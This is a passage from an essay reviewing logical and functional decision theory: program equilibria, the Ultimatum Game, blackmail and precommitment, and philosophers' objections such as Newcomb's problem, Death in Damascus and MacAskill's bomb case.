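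The reply works only if the copy cares about the real player's winnings and cannot tell that it is a copy. The second condition is realistic for some programs, since the simulated players that Cooper and colleagues describe cannot tell that they are simulated. But the reply fails against FairBot2, which searches for a proof about the agent and need not run it. The economists' companion has a better example than the primer's. Yudkowsky uses the proof-searching version there, adds that one could even tell the agent FairBot's move in advance, and concludes that CDT and EDT agents would both defect.

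### Limited proofs and simulated opponents

A program that searches through all possible proofs will never stop if the proof it is looking for doesn't exist, so a practical FairBot2 has to give up after checking proofs up to some length k. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for such programs, and two of them cooperate if k is large enough. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists the required size of k as an open problem.

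Duclaux and colleagues checked results about limited programs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each proof. They also settled an open question about what happens when the limited FairBot2 meets CupodBot. Swapping C and D throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs are mirror images under this swap, so they must make opposite moves. Since no opponent can exploit FairBot2, FairBot2 must defect and CupodBot must cooperate.

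Some matches remain undecided. If a program cooperates only because its own search failed, its opponent has to prove that the search failed, and that proof may be longer than the limit k. PrudentBot avoids a similar difficulty by using PA+1, but for programs with a search limit, the only remedy is to raise the limit.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight kinds of program in which the more profitable kinds became more common. Every run ended in full cooperation, although universal defection was also an equilibrium. When they assumed the opposite answer to the undecided matches, 95.9% of runs ended in full cooperation. These programs could read each other perfectly, which people cannot do. With partial information, cooperation mostly increased as each program learned more about its opponent. But if players can change what their programs do without being detected, the only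 stable outcomes in which nobody randomises are those of the ordinary game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both defect.

Another approach is to repair FairBot1. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 version cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, one simulation eventually cooperates without running another, and every program above it in the chain copies that move. With ε at 5%, a chain contains 20 programs on average. The drawback is that the program also cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues regard this approach as more practical than searching for proofs, especially when the opponent is something like a large neural network. It doesn't extend easily to three players, because each program then has to simulate two others and the number of simulations grows rapidly. Cooper and colleagues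 solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers.

According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing other programs was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

### The Ultimatum Game

Anson next turns to a game that economists have often run in laboratories. A Proposer suggests how to split $10 with a Responder. If the Responder accepts, both get their shares. If the Responder refuses, neither gets anything. The same problem arises whenever there is only one buyer and one seller. If a used car is worth $4,000 to its owner and $7,000 to the only buyer, the price determines how they split a gain of $3,000.

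On the standard analysis, a selfish Responder accepts $1 because it is better than nothing. The Proposer knows this and, if offers must be in whole dollars, offers $1. Real Responders often reject such offers.

An LDT Responder can do much better against a CDT Proposer that reads its code. The Responder adopts a policy of rejecting any offer below $9. The Proposer treats this policy as a fixed fact about the world, however irrational, so it offers $9 and keeps $1 rather than offering less and getting nothing. Arbital's companion for philosophers adds that the LDT agent also gets $9 as Proposer, by offering $1. But the Responder's policy only works if the Proposer knows about it. If a Proposer that can't read code offers $5, the Responder rejects the offer and gets nothing.

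Anson has no derivation for two LDT agents, only what the primer calls a guess. Suppose that the Responder thinks $5 is fair. Accepting every lower offer would invite low offers, but rejecting them all would leave both players with nothing whenever they disagreed slightly about fairness. Yudkowsky therefore suggests accepting an offer of q dollars, where q is below 5, with probability

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

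The Proposer keeps 10 − q if the Responder accepts. With an exponent of exactly 1, the Proposer would expect $5 from any low offer. The extra 0.01 makes low offers slightly worse than fair ones:

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's expected gain | Responder's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

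The primer gives the Proposer $4.98 for an offer of $4 because it rounds the probability to 83% before multiplying.

The rule keeps some of the gains from trade when two people honestly disagree about what is fair. But it deters greed only weakly, since a Proposer who offers $1 expects to lose three cents. If more than about 0.7% of Responders accepted everything, offering everyone $1 would pay better than offering everyone $5. A larger exponent would deter greed more strongly but waste more money when people disagreed. The rule also takes the fair price as given. Yudkowsky suggests $5 because it is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing joint gains according to what each party contributes, but he doesn't derive it from LDT.

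### Was the idea new to economics?

Anson says that, as far as the theory's developers know, this idea appears only in literature inspired by LDT. Yudkowsky makes a similar claim to the economists, but notes that he and his colleagues are not professional economists.

Parts of the idea are older. Game theorists have long known that a fair split can be a Nash equilibrium of the Ultimatum Game if the Responder would reject anything less. They usually dismiss this equilibrium because a selfish Responder would accept a lower offer once it was made. In 2000, Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund showed in *Science* that fair offers can evolve if Proposers know something about which offers a Responder has accepted before.

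Even rejecting greedier demands more often has a precedent. In a 1986 model of lawsuits by Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde, a plaintiff who knows the true damages makes a single settlement demand. The defendant rejects higher demands with higher probability, which discourages plaintiffs from exaggerating. Their defendant is indifferent between paying and going to court, so rejecting costs nothing on average, whereas Yudkowsky's Responder loses money by rejecting. His original contribution may be the claim that a selfish agent should accept this loss in a single encounter to protect its idea of a fair price.

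### Who commits first

The trick that wins $9 from a CDT agent can leave both players with nothing if both use it. An LDT Responder could adopt a policy of rejecting anything under $9, while an LDT Proposer adopts a policy of offering $1 whatever the Responder's policy is. The philosophers' companion calls this "precommitment warfare" and offers no formal solution to it.

Its other example adds a third button to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If either player presses it, both lose $100. An LDT agent moves second, after seeing a CDT agent's move, and its policy is to defect if the CDT agent cooperates and press the third button otherwise. The CDT agent foresees this and cooperates, so it gets nothing and the LDT agent gets $3.

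Now suppose the first player is cleverer and presses the third button unless the LDT agent's policy is to cooperate unconditionally. Under the FDT formula, the LDT agent surrenders, because unconditional cooperation gives it $0 if this blackmailer defects and every other policy gives it −$100. Yudkowsky concedes this in the economists' companion, though he thinks a prudent agent should refuse.

One possible repair is for agents to ignore blackmail altogether. This requires a definition of blackmail that people cannot evade by, say, making themselves enjoy carrying out their threats. Arbital's philosophers' companion also considers a repair like the Ultimatum rule, in which the victim cooperates with probability 98.8% and presses the third button with probability 1.2%. The blackmailer then expects 0.988 × $3 − 0.012 × $100 = $1.76, which is less than the $2 from mutual cooperation. But the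 victim expects to lose $1.20, whereas mutual defection would have paid $1. The companion suggests that doing worse than the Nash equilibrium is probably a sign of a faulty decision theory.

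## Whether the theory describes rational choice or only profitable habits

The primer mostly takes for granted that a decision theory should be judged by how well its followers do. Causal theorists can accept that a CDT agent dies in the desert and still deny that it reasoned badly. In their view, LDT describes habits that would be useful to have, but some of the acts those habits produce are irrational. The companion pieces for philosophers and computer scientists give three arguments against this view, concerning success, how to imagine the choices an agent doesn't make, and whether a theory recommends itself.

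### Why Rachel isn't rich

The argument from success has three premises:

1. Rational choice should get agents what they want.
2. LDT agents end up with more than CDT agents in Newcomb's problem, the hitchhiker case and similar problems.
3. Those problems are fair tests, because they reward agents for what they do and not for how they decide.

Arbital's companion for philosophers quotes a reply from James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. Joyce imagines two players in a version of Newcomb's problem where a psychologist makes the predictions. Rachel takes the extra $1,000, while Irene refuses it and gets $1 million. When Irene asks why Rachel isn't rich too, Rachel answers that the psychologist knew she was the type to take the money, so the million was never there for her and $1,000 was the most she could get. Rachel may well wish she were like Irene, but that is a wish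 for Irene's options. She can still think Irene chose badly, since Irene could have had $1,001,000.

The companion replies by comparing Omega with two predictors who really are unfair. Omicron hits CDT agents on the head with a sledgehammer whatever they choose. Upsilon fills box B only for agents who one-box because "one-boxing" comes first alphabetically. Both respond to the agent's algorithm, whereas Omega fills the box for anyone who will one-box, for whatever reason.

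Joyce also has Rachel say that nothing she does now can change her type. The companion answers that her type is what her reasoning is about to conclude, and she hasn't finished reasoning. It borrows Gary Drescher's example that by raising your hand today, you settle a fact about the universe a billion years ago, namely that its state then would lead to your raising your hand now. A causal theorist can accept this and still distinguish it from Rachel's case, because Drescher's fact is partly about your hand, whereas someone could photograph the contents of box B without knowing anything about Rachel's choice.

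In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and 31% towards one-boxing. The one-boxers would not necessarily accept LDT, since EDT also recommends one-boxing.

Fairness is also hard to define. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They know of no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. But in a footnote they imagine somebody who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet the FDT agent always loses and other agents may win. They think each agent should play against a copy of itself instead, but have no general method for turning unfair problems into fair ones.

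Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and published the objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Schwarz could find no independent standard of fairness by which FDT always does best. The companion for philosophers partly concedes this by saying that each decision theory has its own class of fair problems. Under CDT, a problem is fair only if the results depend on the physical act alone, and no agent does better than a CDT agent in those problems.

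Schwarz adds that success depends on which agents one compares. Among people already looking at a million dollars in a transparent box, those who take both boxes leave with more. FDT agents do better only if the comparison also counts how likely each kind of agent is to find a full box. That comparison is sensible for an engineer deciding what sort of agent to build. But the moral philosopher MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that the engineer's answer depends on the world the agent will live in. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, it would be better to follow another theory. MacAskill also thinks this is the wrong way to judge CDT and EDT, which are theories of which acts are rational, not of which procedure is best to run. The argument from success is therefore not sufficient without the other two.

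### What would have happened otherwise

Causal theorists mainly object that LDT agents act on a falsehood. The rescued traveller is already in the city and will stay there whether or not the driver gets paid, so it seems deluded to think "if I didn't pay, I would have died in the desert".

Yudkowsky starts his answer by noting that the traveller makes only one choice. A world in which the traveller chose differently does not exist, so people can only imagine it, and they need a rule for doing so. CDT's rule changes the physical act and its effects, while LDT's changes the algorithm's output and everything that depends on it. Calling LDT's picture false because it differs from CDT's assumes that CDT's rule is right.

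But anyone can check an agent's prediction about the option it actually takes, and CDT often gets that prediction wrong. The companion gives an example in which the error costs money. Suppose that tax takes half of a player's winnings in Newcomb's problem, but that paying a $900 fee makes them tax-free. A CDT agent that gives box B a two-thirds chance of being full expects about $666,767 from taking both boxes and paying the fee, and about $333,833 from taking both without paying, so it pays. Omega foresaw that it would take both boxes and left box B empty, so the agent keeps $100 instead of $500.

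A more careful CDT agent would notice that it was about to take both boxes, conclude that box B was probably empty, and save the fee. But this self-observation causes trouble in a problem called Death in Damascus. In the version in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017), Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. Yesterday he perfectly predicted whether you would stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he will go to the city he predicted. You value your life at $1,000, and fleeing costs $1. CDT tells you to flee if you are sure you will stay, because Death must then be in Damascus, and to stay if you are sure you will flee.

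Joyce's solution is for the agent to revise its beliefs until both options look equally good. If p is its probability of staying, and so of Death's being in Damascus, this happens when

1,000 × (1 − p) = 1,000 × p − 1

which gives p = 50.05%. The agent then compares its options as if each offered about an even chance of survival, although it knows that Death will find it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it would therefore refuse to pay a dollar for a truly random coin that Death could not predict, even though tossing the coin really would give it an even chance.

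The published version of the Damascus paper, Levinstein and Soares (2020), includes a case where CDT's dominance reasoning rules out the best act. Schwarz is not persuaded by such cases and knows of none where CDT, properly spelled out, goes wrong. The refused coin still looks like a serious problem for CDT. But EDT also handles Death in Damascus correctly, so the case supports LDT only for someone who has already rejected EDT.

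Yudkowsky also argues that LDT's picture is more reasonable in its own right. Anyone who imagines an algorithm giving a different answer should imagine it doing so everywhere it runs, just as anyone who supposes that 91 is prime should suppose so everywhere. The companion admits that a causal theorist can reply that they are imagining a change in a physical event and not thinking about algorithms at all.

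Schwarz sees no impossibility here. Imagining a two-boxer taking one box means imagining someone who decided differently, and such a person could have existed. Schwarz therefore asks why FDT doesn't have the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who one-boxes", which is possible in the ordinary sense. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They answer that the predictor examined the agent's actual function. For the prediction to match the act, the agent must still imagine the predictor treating that function as if it gave a different output, which again means supposing something impossible.

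### Supposing the impossible

Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. Schwarz points out that when mathematicians suppose something false, as in a proof by contradiction, they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT in fact one-boxes, then supposing that it two-boxes would imply that box B is empty, that it holds a million dollars, and that it holds a round square. An agent could not use this to compare its options. Schwarz also asks what else should stay fixed. If FDT gives different outputs in two problems, does changing one also change the other?

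Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians routinely reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and an FDT agent only has to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor would have responded to a different output. The comparison works best while the agent doesn't yet know what it will do, because its alternatives are then like open conjectures. It helps less if a philosopher has already worked out FDT's answer and wants to know whether the rejected option would have been worse.

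Another problem is what determines which events depend on the algorithm. MacAskill describes two calculators that are identical except that the second puts a minus sign in front of an answer exactly when the first doesn't. The two machines are doing the same sums if people in the second calculator's country read the minus sign as "positive", but different sums if they read it as we do. MacAskill concludes that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical object runs until someone interprets its outputs, and so no fact about whether a predictor ran yours.

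Another example does not depend on any philosophy of computation. Suppose that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and that a predictor fills the boxes by nationality. This predictor has no model of anyone's reasoning, so FDT apparently treats the correlation as it would a correlation with a disease and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most realistic predictors are more like this one than like Omega, and that FDT would therefore rarely recommend one-boxing. Abram Demski suggested to him that FDT's defenders could simply accept two-boxing in such cases. That is consistent, but it means that people who one-box because one-boxers get rich should not expect FDT to recommend one-boxing in every case.

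Even the companion texts describe the theory as unfinished. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski said that almost everyone who had thought much about the subject agreed that you control the policy of agents who sufficiently resemble you, but that people could still reasonably disagree about counterfactuals. As recently as 2026, the forum essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* described FDT as too underspecified to give any real recommendations.

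### Hiring the gunman and sending him away

Suppose a CDT agent learns that Omega will soon examine it and set up Newcomb's problem. The agent pays $100 for a gunman who will shoot it unless it leaves box A behind. Omega would then fill box B, and the agent would finish with $999,900. But after Omega has gone, the agent unexpectedly gets the chance to pay another $100 to send the gunman away. It pays, because the boxes can no longer change and it wants both. If Omega foresaw this, box B is empty and the agent finishes with $800.

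The agent has reversed its preference about its own later choice, although it has learned nothing unexpected. Economists usually treat such a reversal as a sign of irrationality. An LDT agent wants the same thing at both times and does not hire anyone.

A CDT agent can also lose money by learning things. In an example from the companion for computer scientists, there is a 10% chance that Omega will fill or empty box B after the player has chosen. An uninformed CDT agent takes only box B, because a 10% chance of affecting the million is worth far more than the $1,000 in box A. Omega foresees this, so the agent gets the million whether Omega fills the box before or after the choice. If someone is going to tell the agent beforehand which case it is in, then 90% of the time it will learn that the box is already settled, take both boxes and get $1,000. With a perfect predictor, its average falls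 from $1,000,000 to $100,900, so it would pay a great deal not to be told.

A CDT agent would rewrite its own code if it could, but it wouldn't turn itself into an LDT agent. Suppose it gains the power to rewrite itself at seven. If Omega will scan its brain at eight, the new code will affect the scan, so the agent wants its new self to take only box B. If Omega scanned it at six, the new code can't affect the scan, so the agent wants its new self to take both boxes, even though an Omega that foresaw the rewriting would leave box B empty. It would also want its new self to cooperate with a clone made after seven but defect against one made before. Yudkowsky calls the result "Son-of-CDT", which follows LDT for correlations that arise after the rewriting and CDT for earlier ones.

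The companion compares this to a rule of following the evidence on every subject except those on which Fred from accounting has an opinion. But it grants that coherence is not enough. "Always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet" is a simple rule, and someone following it would even choose Alphabetical Decision Theory over Causal Decision Theory.

Some causal theorists accept the inconsistency. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Simon Burgess and Joyce both hold that it can be rational to want one's later self to choose differently. MacAskill prefers to assess dispositions and acts separately, each by its causal effects. Someone whose character others can read does well to become a cooperator, just as someone who wants to do good may do well to become someone who keeps promises without calculating. Defecting can still be rational on a particular occasion, and the cooperator then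 acts irrationally from a disposition it was rational to acquire.

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather keep the word "rational" for procedures that the best theory of choice endorses, so the disagreement is partly about a word. But the two views also recommend different choices to someone who first hears of Newcomb's problem after Omega has left, and who therefore had no earlier reason to acquire the disposition to take one box. This person should take both boxes under MacAskill's approach and only one under LDT.

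Schwarz suggests getting the same benefits by changing what a CDT agent cares about. A CDT agent that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and one with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Evolution may have given people such feelings for this reason. Schwarz would build such an agent for a world like ours, and accepts that it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which almost never comes up.

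### Schwarz's procreation case

In Schwarz's main example of FDT agents living worse lives, a person must decide whether to have children. Having them would make this person miserable, though a miserable life is still far better than never existing. The person's father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the father would probably have had none, and the person would never have existed. An FDT agent therefore has children and is miserable. A CDT agent reasons that it already exists whatever it chooses, so it has no children and is happier.

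A commenter objected that the father's reasoning depends on a grandfather who followed FDT, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason to have children, so the family could never have started. Schwarz answered that the case involves only a significant probability that the father chose the same way.

A better defence is that both children in the comparison have an FDT father. If each child's father had followed the child's own theory, few CDT children would have been born. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted the same adjustment for the game with the copied agent. But the person choosing has only one father, and it is hard to see why they should care how the comparison would go with a different one.

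### MacAskill's bomb

In MacAskill's case, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking Left means you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you to see which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right, and put nothing in it otherwise. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She wrote you a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

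CDT recommends taking Right, because taking Left would set off the bomb. EDT also recommends Right, because you already know about the bomb and taking Left would be evidence that you will die. FDT recommends Left. An agent with that policy nearly always finds Left empty and pays nothing, whereas one that takes Right always pays $100. The policy of taking Left has the better average outcome unless burning to death is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion.

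MacAskill argues that this breaks a principle that any decision theory should satisfy, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when you know exactly what each option will bring, take the one that brings the most. Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted a milder breach. In their blackmail example, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000 if the blackmailer carries on regardless. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09% of those who refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses even with the letter in its hand. It starts paying once the error rate passes 0.1%. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which it pays, which must be a slip for 0.11%.)

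Demski replied beneath MacAskill's post that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it. Someone who judges policies by the probabilities that held before the prediction will prefer Left, because agents who would take Left almost never see a bomb. On this view, the person who does see one has lost an extremely good bet. MacAskill had objected that judging by earlier probabilities would make you order an avocado sandwich even after discovering that you prefer hummus. Demski answered that it wouldn't, because the best policy from the start is to order whichever you turn out to prefer.

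That answers the sandwich example but not the bomb example, where the player knows how the bet came out before choosing and can still avoid the loss by paying $100. Demski was less certain about this part of the theory than the reply suggests. In the exchange with Open Philanthropy, Demski called it a basic problem that nobody knows which earlier probabilities an agent should use, and said it was reasonable to think that the whole approach of ignoring later evidence was doomed.

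Another commenter noticed that MacAskill does not say what the simulated player saw. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, an agent can plan to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. The predictor will then nearly always leave Left empty, and the agent will survive the predictor's rare mistakes. That policy is consistent with FDT. The case is a problem for the theory only if the simulation also saw a bomb. The player might then be the simulation, in which case taking Left saves the real player $100. But someone who cares only about their own survival, and not about the person they might be a simulation of, still has good reason to take Right.

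The argument has continued on the forums. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing must be right if the agent and the predictor both depend on the same decision procedure. MacAskill already grants this in his case, since the predictor ran a simulation, but he denies that it still matters when the bomb is in plain view. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) proposes keeping all of the theory's practical recommendations but explaining them as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration from outside decision theory. This makes taking Left easier to understand, as a kind of loyalty to an earlier plan, but it gives up Yudkowsky's claim that a purely selfish agent would take Left simply because it was rational.
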